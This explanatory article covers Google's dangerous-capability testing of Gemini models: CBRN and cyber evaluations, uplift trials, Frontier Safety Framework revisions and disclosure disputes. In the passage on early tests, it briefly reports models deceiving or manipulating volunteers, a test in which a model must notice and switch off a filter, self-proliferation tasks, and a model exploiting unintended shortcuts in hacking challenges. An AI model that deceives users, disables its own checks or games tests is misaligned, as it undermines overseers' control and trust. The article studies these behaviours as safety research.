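# How Google tests Gemini for chemical, biological and other dangerous capabilities, before and after the August 2026 move of its AI responsibility team

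## What dangerous-capability tests are, and which Google teams have been responsible for them

Google develops Gemini, a family of general-purpose AI models, in its laboratory, Google DeepMind. In August 2026, news broke that Google was moving its AI responsibility team out of the laboratory and into global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team had about 90 people, and its duties included testing Gemini for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Who runs these tests matters because the results affect whether Google releases a model and with what safeguards. Testers need early access to unfinished models and enough independence to report unwelcome results.

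### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could help cause serious harm. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Google DeepMind (2023) listed abilities that researchers thought future systems might plausibly acquire, including mounting cyberattacks, deceiving people in conversation, manipulating them into harmful acts, developing biological or chemical weapons, and operating other high-risk AI systems. By April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was describing these tests as a regular practice for its most advanced models, including Gemini.

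A model's ability to do something is separate from how often it refuses to. Suppose a company trains a model to decline all requests for chess advice. A refusal test counts how often the model declines when someone asks for a move, while a capability test measures how strong its moves are when it does play. The model might refuse 99 requests in 100 and play like a master on the hundredth, and whoever found the wording that worked could use it again. An attacker may also be able to remove the refusals altogether. Google DeepMind gave this in 2025 as a reason to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, since someone who has them can bypass the safety guardrails. A capability test therefore estimates what someone could do with the model after getting past its safeguards.

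If a model also refuses to answer half the questions in a capability test, its score understates what it knows. Testers have to get around the refusals before they can use the score to measure the model's ability.

Much of the testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, meaning the risk that a model helps someone develop, prepare or carry out an attack of one of these kinds. A model would not be marked down for explaining to a pupil why some smoke detectors contain radioactive americium, because testers look for help with the steps that ordinarily stop people from mounting an attack. In an early 2026 job advertisement, *Chemist (FTC - 12 Month Fixed Term Contract)*, Google DeepMind named those steps for chemical weapons as obtaining precursors, synthesis and weaponisation. The laboratory wanted a chemist with a doctorate and at least two years' further experience,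 which suggests how much knowledge it takes to judge whether a model's answer would work in practice.

Experts do part of this work by red teaming, acting as adversaries who try to get harmful help from a model. Google's *End-to-end responsibility* (2024) describes red teamers as "ethical hackers" who break the company's policies on purpose to find weaknesses. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) distinguishes security red teaming, which simulates real attacks on a system, from content red teaming, which looks for harmful output. Red teaming can test a model's safeguards, by trying to get past its refusals, and its capabilities, by judging how useful the resulting answers are.

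How capable a model looks in a test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance through prompts, tools and computing time. A model asked to multiply two very long numbers in a single quick reply may get the answer wrong, but with a calculator and a second attempt it will probably get it right. A determined user would give it a calculator, so a test without one gives false reassurance. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an entry in an outside survey of AI safety groups, lists underelicitation among its critiques of Google's laboratory.

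Testers must also be clear about which version of a model they tested. Engineers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A model learning to identify birdsong may confuse a wren with a robin at its second-week checkpoint but not at its fourth-week one. A reassuring result on an early checkpoint therefore becomes less reliable as training continues. In 2024, Google drew a related distinction between "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which apply at different points in a model's life. Broadly, development evaluations guide the people building the model, and assurance evaluations inform the people deciding whether it is fit to release.

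In a transparency report for the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, Google described the tests as a signal of how close a model is to a capability threshold. They do not give a simple verdict of safe or unsafe. Google also said it might bring in outside evaluators where it needed their expertise. The thresholds come from the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's rules for severe risks from its most capable models, first published in May 2024.

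### A worked example of uplift

Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they could manage without generative AI. If someone can assemble a bookcase in three hours with the printed manual and in two hours with a model's advice, the uplift is the hour saved. The finished bookcase does not count as uplift, because the person could have built it with the manual alone.

Researchers can measure uplift by comparing a group that has access to a model with one that doesn't. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong (2024) cited an OpenAI study in which two groups planned a biological attack. The group with access to a language model planned slightly better than the group without it.

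In an invented example, 40 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task of 20 steps, such as growing a strain of baker's yeast and confirming its identity. The organisers randomly assign 20 of them to use web search alone and the other 20 to use both web search and the model. On average, the web-search group completes four steps (20%) and the group with the model completes seven (35%).

The uplift is 35 − 20 = 15 percentage points, or three steps. The same result could be reported as a 75% improvement, since 35 / 20 = 1.75, which sounds much more alarming. Since the organisers assigned the groups at random, the gap is evidence that the model caused the improvement.

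The strength of the evidence depends on the number of people tested. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference with 20 people per group is 20 × √(2/20), or about 6.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 2 to 28 points. With eight people per group, the interval would extend below zero, so the result would be consistent with the model making no difference.

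Even a precise average is, by itself, a poor measure of real danger. An average of 35% could mean that everyone with the model completed seven steps and got stuck on the eighth, so nobody finished. It could also mean that seven of the 20 people completed the whole task and the other 13 completed no steps. If only a finished product can do harm, the second outcome is much more dangerous, even though the score is the same.

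The experiment also differs from a real attack. Growing yeast in a supplied laboratory requires no secrecy, no hard-to-get materials and no wish to hurt anyone. Real attackers may be more skilled than the novices, and the model might help them more or less than it helped the novices. The danger to the public also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage a successful one would do, which the experiment doesn't measure. If the participants used a version without safeguards, and the safeguards on the released product work, the result will overstate how much help an ordinary user could get from that product.

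Tests can also understate the danger. Novices with one afternoon and no practice at prompting may get much less from a model than a patient user would over several months, which is another example of the elicitation problem.

The definition compares what a person can do with the model to what they could do without any generative AI, so Gemini could show 15 points of uplift even if a rival model already on sale gave the same help. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous the world becomes when Google releases the model.

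### Where the responsibility teams sat from 2023 to July 2026

Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, with the Brain team from Google Research. Pichai and Hassabis, the chief executives of Google and DeepMind, announced the merger to employees in *Google DeepMind*, and said that responsible AI research would stay in Google Research under James Manyika, alongside privacy, security and quantum computing. DeepMind had its own responsibility and governance staff, but much of Google's responsible AI research was now outside the unit that would build the company's most capable models.

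Google changed this a year later, in April 2024, when Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) described the transfer as part of a wider consolidation of the company's model-building teams. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams into Trust and Safety, a central group where it was putting more money into AI testing. In 2026, some members of the AI responsibility team feared losing the closeness to model builders that Pichai had given as the reason for the 2024 transfer.

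At that time a different group, the Frontier Safety team, developed and ran the dangerous-capability tests and worked on the framework, according to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. It belonged to the laboratory's AGI Safety and Alignment team, whose researchers study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent it. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) Shah and colleagues mentioned the Ethics and Responsibility teams separately, as collaborators.

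In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote that much of this work had once happened inside their own team but now involved "a huge number of teams across Google". They still conducted risk assessments with many partner teams, and they credited partner teams with the published methods for testing cyberattack skills and harmful manipulation.

Job advertisements show part of this shift. In late 2025 Google DeepMind was hiring a research engineer under "AI Responsibility" to build and maintain CBRN evaluations and explain the results to decision-makers. The chemist's post of early 2026 had similar duties (designing tests, red teaming and briefing executives) but belonged to a team called Responsible Development and Innovation. The similarity suggests, but does not prove, that this team was part of the group whose transfer to global affairs became public in August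 2026 and was due in early September. It is also unclear how many of the 90 people came from the Responsible AI teams that Pichai transferred in 2024.

### What the AI responsibility team did, and what other groups did

The Wall Street Journal's reporting on the move gives the fullest public description of the team's duties. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, by Blueprint for Free Speech, relays the Journal's account that the team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, led the team.

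A CBRN test assesses what a malicious person could achieve with a model's help, and it requires chemists, biologists and other specialists. A study of psychological effects examines how a chatbot affects ordinary people who use it as Google intended, perhaps for company or advice. A model could pass every CBRN test and still harm some of its users.

The AGI Safety and Alignment team, by contrast, focuses on what a model might do of its own accord. Its researchers work on alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (trying to understand a model's internal workings), and ways of monitoring AI agents that might evade oversight. Google's security staff help build the systems that monitor agents inside the company, and a dedicated AI red team looks for security and privacy flaws in Google's products.

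These groups' responsibilities overlapped, especially in CBRN. Google's *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Mitigations, DeepMind* (2026), a job advertisement from April of that year, describes a role that involved both building defences against misuse, such as safety training and monitoring, and developing evaluations for CBRN and cyber risks. Some overlap is natural, since people who build a safeguard need to measure whether it works. But it means that the AI responsibility team was one of several groups involved in testing Gemini for weapons risks, and an outsider cannot attribute each published result to a particular team.

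Running the tests was separate from deciding whether to release a model. Google said in its 2025 progress report that executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI made launch decisions after weighing the evaluation results, the safeguards and the remaining risks. The testers influenced those decisions through what they measured and how they explained it. A critical capability level is the point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. In Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), published six weeks before news of the move, King said that if Google found a model reaching such a level and lacked suitable protections, "then we would not be launching". She said that this had not yet happened, citing tests that Google runs throughout development.

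## May 2024 to September 2025: the first thresholds and the first published results

### The tests before the thresholds

Google tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities before it had written down how it would respond to a bad result. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the early tests in a 2024 paper, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Shah and colleagues called the tests the broadest such suite published up to then. They said Google DeepMind regularly ran them on its leading models, including Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2, a family of models that anyone can download.

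Phuong described the four areas of testing in the July 2024 talk. In the cybersecurity tests, a model tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text. In the persuasion tests, volunteers chatted with a model that tried to win their trust, keep up a lie or talk them into something against their own interests. The self-proliferation tests covered skills a model could use to keep itself running without human help, such as building a product that people would pay for. In the self-reasoning tests, testers might ask a model to write an angry email containing a swear word while a filter blocked swear words. The model could succeed only by noticing the filter and switching it off.

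Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023), gives results in the same four areas. The models solved various entry-level hacking challenges but struggled with challenges that needed longer exploration and planning. They sometimes deceived or influenced the volunteers, with mixed results. They were not close to succeeding at most self-proliferation tasks, and without hints they generally failed to notice that they could change their own surroundings.

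Google tested separately for weapons-related risks, which none of the four areas covered. For biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the models answered 50 adversarial questions per subject, and specialists graded how accurate each answer was and how much a non-expert could do with it. For chemistry, Google used more than 360 closed-ended questions and no human graders. Google concluded that the models were unlikely to give out information that would lead to catastrophic harm.

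These results were reassuring about the models of the day but provided little evidence about later ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by two or three months, and Phuong said that it scored about 20% higher on most of the benchmarks. The team then worked on elicitation, which raised the model's scores by roughly another 30% within a few weeks. Phuong also said that the tests were much easier than the dangerous tasks they represented, and that the laboratory needed harder tests and clear thresholds for action. In a late 2023 exercise, forecasters with strong track records had expected some critical capabilities to arrive as early as 2025.

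### Version 1.0, May 2024: two biological thresholds

Google DeepMind published its first thresholds, called critical capability levels (CCLs), on 17 May 2024 in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. To set them, it identified the main ways a model could cause severe harm, and then the minimum capabilities a model would need for each. The framework set seven CCLs across autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

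Two of the seven CCLs were biological. A model would reach "bio amateur enablement level 1" if it could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats, increasing that person's ability to cause severe harm compared with other means. It would reach "bio expert enablement level 1" if it could significantly help someone with at least a doctorate develop new threats that could cause a high-severity incident. The first CCL dealt with the number of possible attackers, since amateurs lack the knowledge to develop many known agents. The second dealt with how severe the worst attack could be, since very few agents can do exceptional harm and an expert might find another. Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons had no CCL, although Google DeepMind already ran tests in all three areas and named them as candidates for one.

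The laboratory aimed to test its models every time effective compute (roughly, training compute adjusted for better methods) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Because a model could improve between rounds, the alarm had to be set below the CCL. Suppose a CCL corresponds to a score of 80 on some test, and models gain at most 15 points between rounds. An alarm at 65 would go off before a model reached 80, but with an alarm at 75, a model could score 74 in one round and 89 in the next, passing the CCL without warning.

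When a model reached the alert threshold, Google DeepMind would draw up a response plan. It could choose from five levels of security against theft of the model's weights and four levels of safeguards on its use, but it had not yet decided which levels each CCL required. If the safeguards were not ready, it would pause further deployment or development, or take other steps, such as more precise testing, to make sure that no model reached a CCL unprotected.

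Shah and colleagues agreed with commentators that version 1.0 contained no commitments, but said that the science was young and that what mattered was whether the work got done. As evidence, they cited the tests of Gemini 1.5, which they thought were enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. A model that fails an easy task will probably fail a hard one, so easy tests can support that conclusion, but only until models start to pass them.

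### Version 2.0, February 2025: one threshold for all four kinds of weapon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, dated 4 February 2025, replaced the two biological CCLs with a single one called "CBRN uplift 1". A model reached it if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" (laboratory procedures with both peaceful and harmful uses) and thereby substantially increase the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

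The new wording in version 2.0 added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It no longer covered help to experts, only help to people with few resources. A model that helped a well-funded virologist design a new pathogen, but was of little use to anyone else, could have reached a CCL under version 1.0 but not under version 2.0.

Once a model reached the CCL, its developers now had to build safeguards and write a safety case, a reviewable argument that the safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body had to find the safety case adequate before the model went on general release. Version 1.0 had required safety cases only for its higher levels of safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) explained the change by saying that all critical capabilities warranted the full process. To protect the weights, the laboratory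 recommended the second of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation. It reasoned that a leak could do great damage, but that the low-resourced actors in question were unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

Other parts became looser. Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold and three-month intervals with testing "regularly". Google DeepMind had said in version 1.0 that it would pause or take other protective steps if safeguards were not ready, but in version 2.0 it said that the response plan "may involve" a pause. Version 2.0 also gave the alarm its lasting name, the alert threshold.

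### Gemini 2.5 Pro arrives without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, about seven weeks after version 2.0, and described it as its most capable model yet. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing.

Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare the omission with three public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, including dangerous-capability test results where disclosing them was responsible. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, said that companies that couldn't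 keep even their voluntary promises were releasing models too quickly. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared the practice to putting a car or a plane on the market and looking into its safety later.

Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". It did not answer Nolan and Kahn's question about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

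Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. In it, the company said that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after general release, and that a report on dangerous-capability tests was coming soon. Bankston called the six-page card "meager", according to Fortune, while a Google spokesperson called any suggestion of broken commitments "inaccurate". Gülen (2025) noted in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage.

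The disagreement is over whether an "experimental" or "preview" model counts as a public release. The critics have the stronger argument. The White House pledge, as Nolan and Kahn report it, covered what a company makes available to the public, and people outside Google could use the model from March, whatever the company called it. But the complaint was about publication, and nobody showed that Google had skipped the tests.

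The full technical report followed on 17 June, but on 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, counted 60 British lawmakers among the signatories, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 parliamentarians. Baroness Kidron, a signatory, said that voluntary promises work only if they are transparent, and that people need to know when testing took place and who did it.

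### What the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro found

Google said in its June report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no CCL. The company ran two kinds of CBRN tests itself.

The first was a set of multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks: virology questions from the research group SecureBio, parts of LAB-Bench (which covers laboratory protocols, cloning and genetic sequences), and the biology and chemistry sections of WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Google shuffled the order of the answers over 100 runs, in case the model favoured a particular position, and presented the average scores in a chart. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model on every benchmark, and the differences were statistically significant.

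Google regards the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A low score is therefore good evidence of safety, but a high score doesn't show whether the model is dangerous. As scores rose, Google relied more on the second kind of test to make its decision.

That test consisted of open-ended questions about separate steps in a longer process, ranging from questions a novice might ask to ones only an experienced specialist could pose or answer. Experts in biological, radiological and nuclear risks judged how accurate, complete and usable the replies were. They found many replies detailed and accurate, and some "potentially actionable". But the model did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", so Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL. Google added that earlier models would already have provided much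 of the same information. It had no open-ended chemistry test of its own and relied on outside groups for that.

One outside group assembled specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics to play attackers on a set mission with limited time and resources. The specialists used the model to draw up a plan, and the group graded it for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate help with experiments, but the steps were too general to help a malicious person. Another group, which did not measure uplift, found the model's radiological and nuclear answers accurate but short on technical detail. The outside groups tested a preview version from May rather than the final one, and Google DeepMind's own experts rated how serious the findings were and whether any crossed a CCL.

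Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cybersecurity alert threshold for significant help with high-impact attacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. The table shows how many challenges this model solved, and how many Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which came out in August, solved.

| Cybersecurity challenges solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 |
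|---|---|---|
| Autonomous attack, easy | 74 of 76 | 73 of 76 |
| Autonomous attack, medium | 11 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Autonomous attack, hard | 1 of 13 | 3 of 13 |
| Key skills, easy | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Key skills, medium | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Key skills, hard | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

These counts depend heavily on how many attempts Google allowed, because it counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving the challenge in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and a 92% chance in 50. On the key skills challenges, Google allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts and most older models 10 to 30, so some of the apparent progress may come from the extra attempts. Deep Think's lower "hard" score doesn't show a decline, because Google had made a few of the challenges more difficult in the meantime.

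### August 2025: Deep Think reaches the CBRN alert threshold

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold for CBRN uplift 1. Google could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself, and needed further study to decide.

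The finding came mainly from a new exercise. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through specific attack scenarios, considering everything an attacker with few resources would need. Google then asked them how much more likely the attacker would be to succeed with the model, and how much time it would save. The experts disagreed about how likely an attack was to succeed in the first place, but estimated that the model gave "substantial uplift in some parts of the harm journey" compared with web searches. Google gave no figures for these estimates and withheld the scenarios to prevent misuse.

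Expert estimates are weaker evidence than a controlled uplift trial. The card also included more reassuring evidence. On the open-ended questions, Deep Think still failed to help consistently with every bottleneck. In interim results, outside testers found errors in its answers that only an expert would spot. Google also noted that a real attacker would need restricted materials and specialised skills.

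Six weeks earlier, Google had written that models developed before its next regular round of testing were unlikely to reach the CBRN threshold. Deep Think was more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fifteen experts had examined it in a way that Google had not reported for 2.5 Pro. The card doesn't separate the effects of greater capability and closer scrutiny, so Gemini 2.5 Pro might have come closer to the alert threshold if it had been examined the same way. The procedure did work in one respect, because Google recognised that Deep Think differed exceptionally from earlier models and ran the full set of tests before launch.

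Version 2.0 required a safety case only for a model that had reached a CCL. Google prepared one anyway, as a precaution, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch. The safeguards included blocks on dangerous answers, limits on how fast people could use the model, and automated monitoring that passed suspicious conversations to human reviewers, whose reviews could lead to account closures. Google reasoned that making a weapon would take many exchanges over a long period, giving it many chances to detect the attempt. Security for the model's weights already matched the recommended RAND level.

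### How much each company disclosed

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on AI, compared what companies had published about their tests. It rated the detail on each kind of risk and counted the pages. For Google, it used the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, which had by then grown from six pages to 17.

| Company and model | Pages in document | Pages on frontier risk tests | Detail on biological and chemical tests |
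|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 Opus | 122 | 36 | High |
| OpenAI, o3 | 31.5 | 16 | Moderate |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 | Moderate |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 | Minimal |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 22 | 0 | None |
| Zhipu AI, GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 | None |
| xAI, Grok 3 | No card found | 0 | None |

Page counts are a crude measure, and the Anthropic and OpenAI documents each covered two models. The types of test are more informative. Anthropic reported more than ten biological evaluations, including an uplift trial on acquiring bioweapons. Google reported three public benchmarks and its experts' open-ended questions. An uplift trial comes much closer to measuring what Google's CCL describes. In cybersecurity, though, the institute rated Google's detail as high and OpenAI's as moderate, and credited Google with releasing its test suite for others to use.

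The institute also had a panel of experts grade the companies on overall safety. The summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) attributed OpenAI's move ahead of Google DeepMind partly to its greater transparency, which included publishing a whistleblowing policy and supplying information for the index. By December, all three companies had a C+ or a C (Fortune, 2025).

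The result of a second comparison, from late 2025, depended on which Gemini model the reviewer chose. The Future of Life Institute correctly listed Gemini 2.5 Pro as below the CBRN alert threshold, but its table did not cover Deep Think, which had reached that threshold in August. The institute also recorded that Anthropic and OpenAI had run their final safety tests on the same versions they released, but did not record this for Google.

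### Version 3.0, September 2025: a threshold based on expected harm

On 22 September, Google reworded the CBRN threshold again in its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025). Under that version, a model reaches CBRN uplift level 1 if, in a set of reference scenarios, it helps attackers with few or moderate resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines the baseline as a world without generative AI, which Google had already used for Deep Think.

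Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raises the yearly chance of an event that would injure 100,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, it adds ten expected injuries a year, even though the event remains very unlikely. Applying the new definition therefore requires estimating how often people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed, as well as how much the model helps each of them.

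It is unclear whether this made the threshold easier or harder to reach. It was widened to include people with medium resources, and it no longer required a "substantial increase" in ability. But the harm had to be severe within scenarios Google chose, and Google published neither the scenarios nor a figure for how much additional harm counted. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the aim was to single out the threats that warranted the most rigorous governance.

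A model at the CCL now needed an approved safety case before any external deployment. Version 2.0 had required one only before general release, so a preview like the one in the model card dispute could have gone out without that review even if the model had reached a CCL. Google also committed to assessing risk before the first external deployment of each new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities.

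In version 3.0, Google stated for the first time when it would accept a risk. A model that had reached no CCL was acceptable with respect to severe risks. A model that had reached one could be acceptable if safeguards reduced the risk to a proportionate level, and Google could consider what rival models already offered when judging this. If a competitor's model was just as capable and had few safeguards, the extra risk from releasing Gemini was "likely low". Google thus used a world without generative AI as the baseline for deciding whether a model had reached a threshold, but could take existing AI models into account when deciding whether to release it. This makes some sense because withholding Gemini does little good if the same help is available elsewhere, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

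Google removed the explicit reference to putting development or deployment on hold, which left the safety case review as the means of stopping a release. It also added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. These rules were in force when Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and stayed in force until version 3.1 added a lower tier of thresholds in April 2026.

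## November 2025 to mid-2026: how Gemini 3 Pro and its successors were tested

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, while the AI responsibility team was still part of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind published the test results in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), its first full report under version 3.0 of the framework. Google concluded that the model had reached no critical capability level (CCL), although it was above the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

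During the model's development, testers ran quick automated benchmarks on several candidate versions, often at the end of a training run. They used the scores to decide whether a version needed another round of the slower dangerous-capability tests.

### Choosing the weapons scenarios

Google began its CBRN work by looking for scenarios in which Gemini 3 Pro could plausibly help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It drew on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. It then estimated how much harm each scenario might cause and used the estimates to set priorities. Google called these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical evidence about such attacks.

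Very uncertain estimates of harm can still be good enough to rank scenarios. If one scenario might add between 100 and 10,000 expected injuries and another between 0.1 and 10, testers know which to examine first. The same estimates are less useful for deciding whether a model has reached the CCL, because that depends on the actual size of the harm.

Google's open-ended questions covered a wider range of attackers than the CCL did, varying their budgets, equipment and intended harms. For red teaming, Google divided each scenario into stages and summarised what someone could learn about each stage from the internet alone. The experts could then compare Gemini's help at each stage with what a web search would provide.

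### What the questions and the red teaming found

Google again used multiple-choice questions from outside benchmarks as a first, rough signal. Gemini 3 Pro scored significantly higher than earlier models on LAB-Bench, with a notable gain over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on questions about cloning DNA. Scores on SecureBio's virology questions, which test laboratory troubleshooting, did not change significantly.

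Testers asked the open-ended questions individually or in fixed sequences. They looked for signs that the answers would help an attacker do something the attacker otherwise could not. The answers were mostly accurate, but contained little not already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need.

Red teamers had more freedom, since they could keep trying to get useful help from the model. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, they found that it mainly saved time by summarising public information. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, but again added little to what was already on the web. Google judged the uplift minimal in all four areas.

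Saving an attacker time is still uplift, so Google's conclusion also depends on its judgement that the time saved would not lead to more severe harm. That is plausible if attackers fail because they lack skill or materials, but less so if many of them give up because the reading takes too long. Google published no evidence on how often that happens.

Google's experts combined all this evidence in what the company called a "holistic, expert-led decision". Google gave no scores for the open-ended questions or the red teaming, and no rule for weighing one kind of test against another. The full set of CBRN tests used a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google said general benchmarks showed no material change in the final version, and that a limited set of extra CBRN tests gave it no reason to repeat the whole assessment.

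### A laboratory trial with novices

Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that measured how much AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated the trial and helped to fund it. Google called the results a useful signal but did not publish them.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the finished trial. The design matches, although the researchers give their organisation's name as Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants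 worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with access to the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes were too few for the trial to measure the difference precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

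In the cell culture task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

Models help much more with work done on a computer than with work in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered about 5% of questions correctly with ordinary internet access and more than 17% with a model's help. Tests that rely on written questions may therefore overstate how much a model helps in the laboratory.

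The laboratory trial only partly supports Google's conclusion about novices. Participants struggled with the cloning task, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Gemini 3 Pro improved notably on the written questions about cloning, so a trial of mid-2025 models could understate what the newer model can do.

### Below a threshold that an older model had reached

Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached neither the CBRN CCL nor the alert threshold for it. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that alert threshold in August, but Google said further analysis had since ruled out that it had reached the CCL.

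The new model was at least as good on the biology benchmarks that Google discussed, so weaker scientific ability does not explain the difference. Between the two assessments, Google had rewritten the threshold in terms of expected harm, calling the new version "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Gemini 3*, a review of the release, that Google was relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing) and had no good plan for noticing when a model acquired it.

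Expected harm is a reasonable measure because the framework is meant to prevent harm. But Google changed the threshold and the model at the same time and did not report how Gemini 3 Pro would have done under the old threshold, so the model's result does not show that dangerous capability has fallen since August. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution.

### Cyberattacks

For cybersecurity, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and computer worms. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what each phase had cost and how much of the work AI might automate. Google meant the tests to show how far a model could cut those costs.

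Google concentrated on the 12 hardest challenges in its older set of 50, each of which tests a single skill. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with six for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model had fewer attempts at each challenge (75, compared with 100), but it had better tools and more steps per attempt, which may account for some of the gain. On two challenges, it found a shortcut that the designers had not intended. Google counted both as solved because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

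Google had commissioned 13 harder challenges, which simulate a whole multi-stage attack, because the old set was becoming too easy. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

Failing all 13 is informative if the model had many attempts. Suppose an attack has four stages and the model has an even chance of passing each one. It would complete one attempt in 16, and would almost certainly succeed at least once in 75 attempts. Repeated failure therefore suggests that each challenge contained some stage that the model could hardly ever pass. (Google did not say how many attempts it allowed on the new set.)

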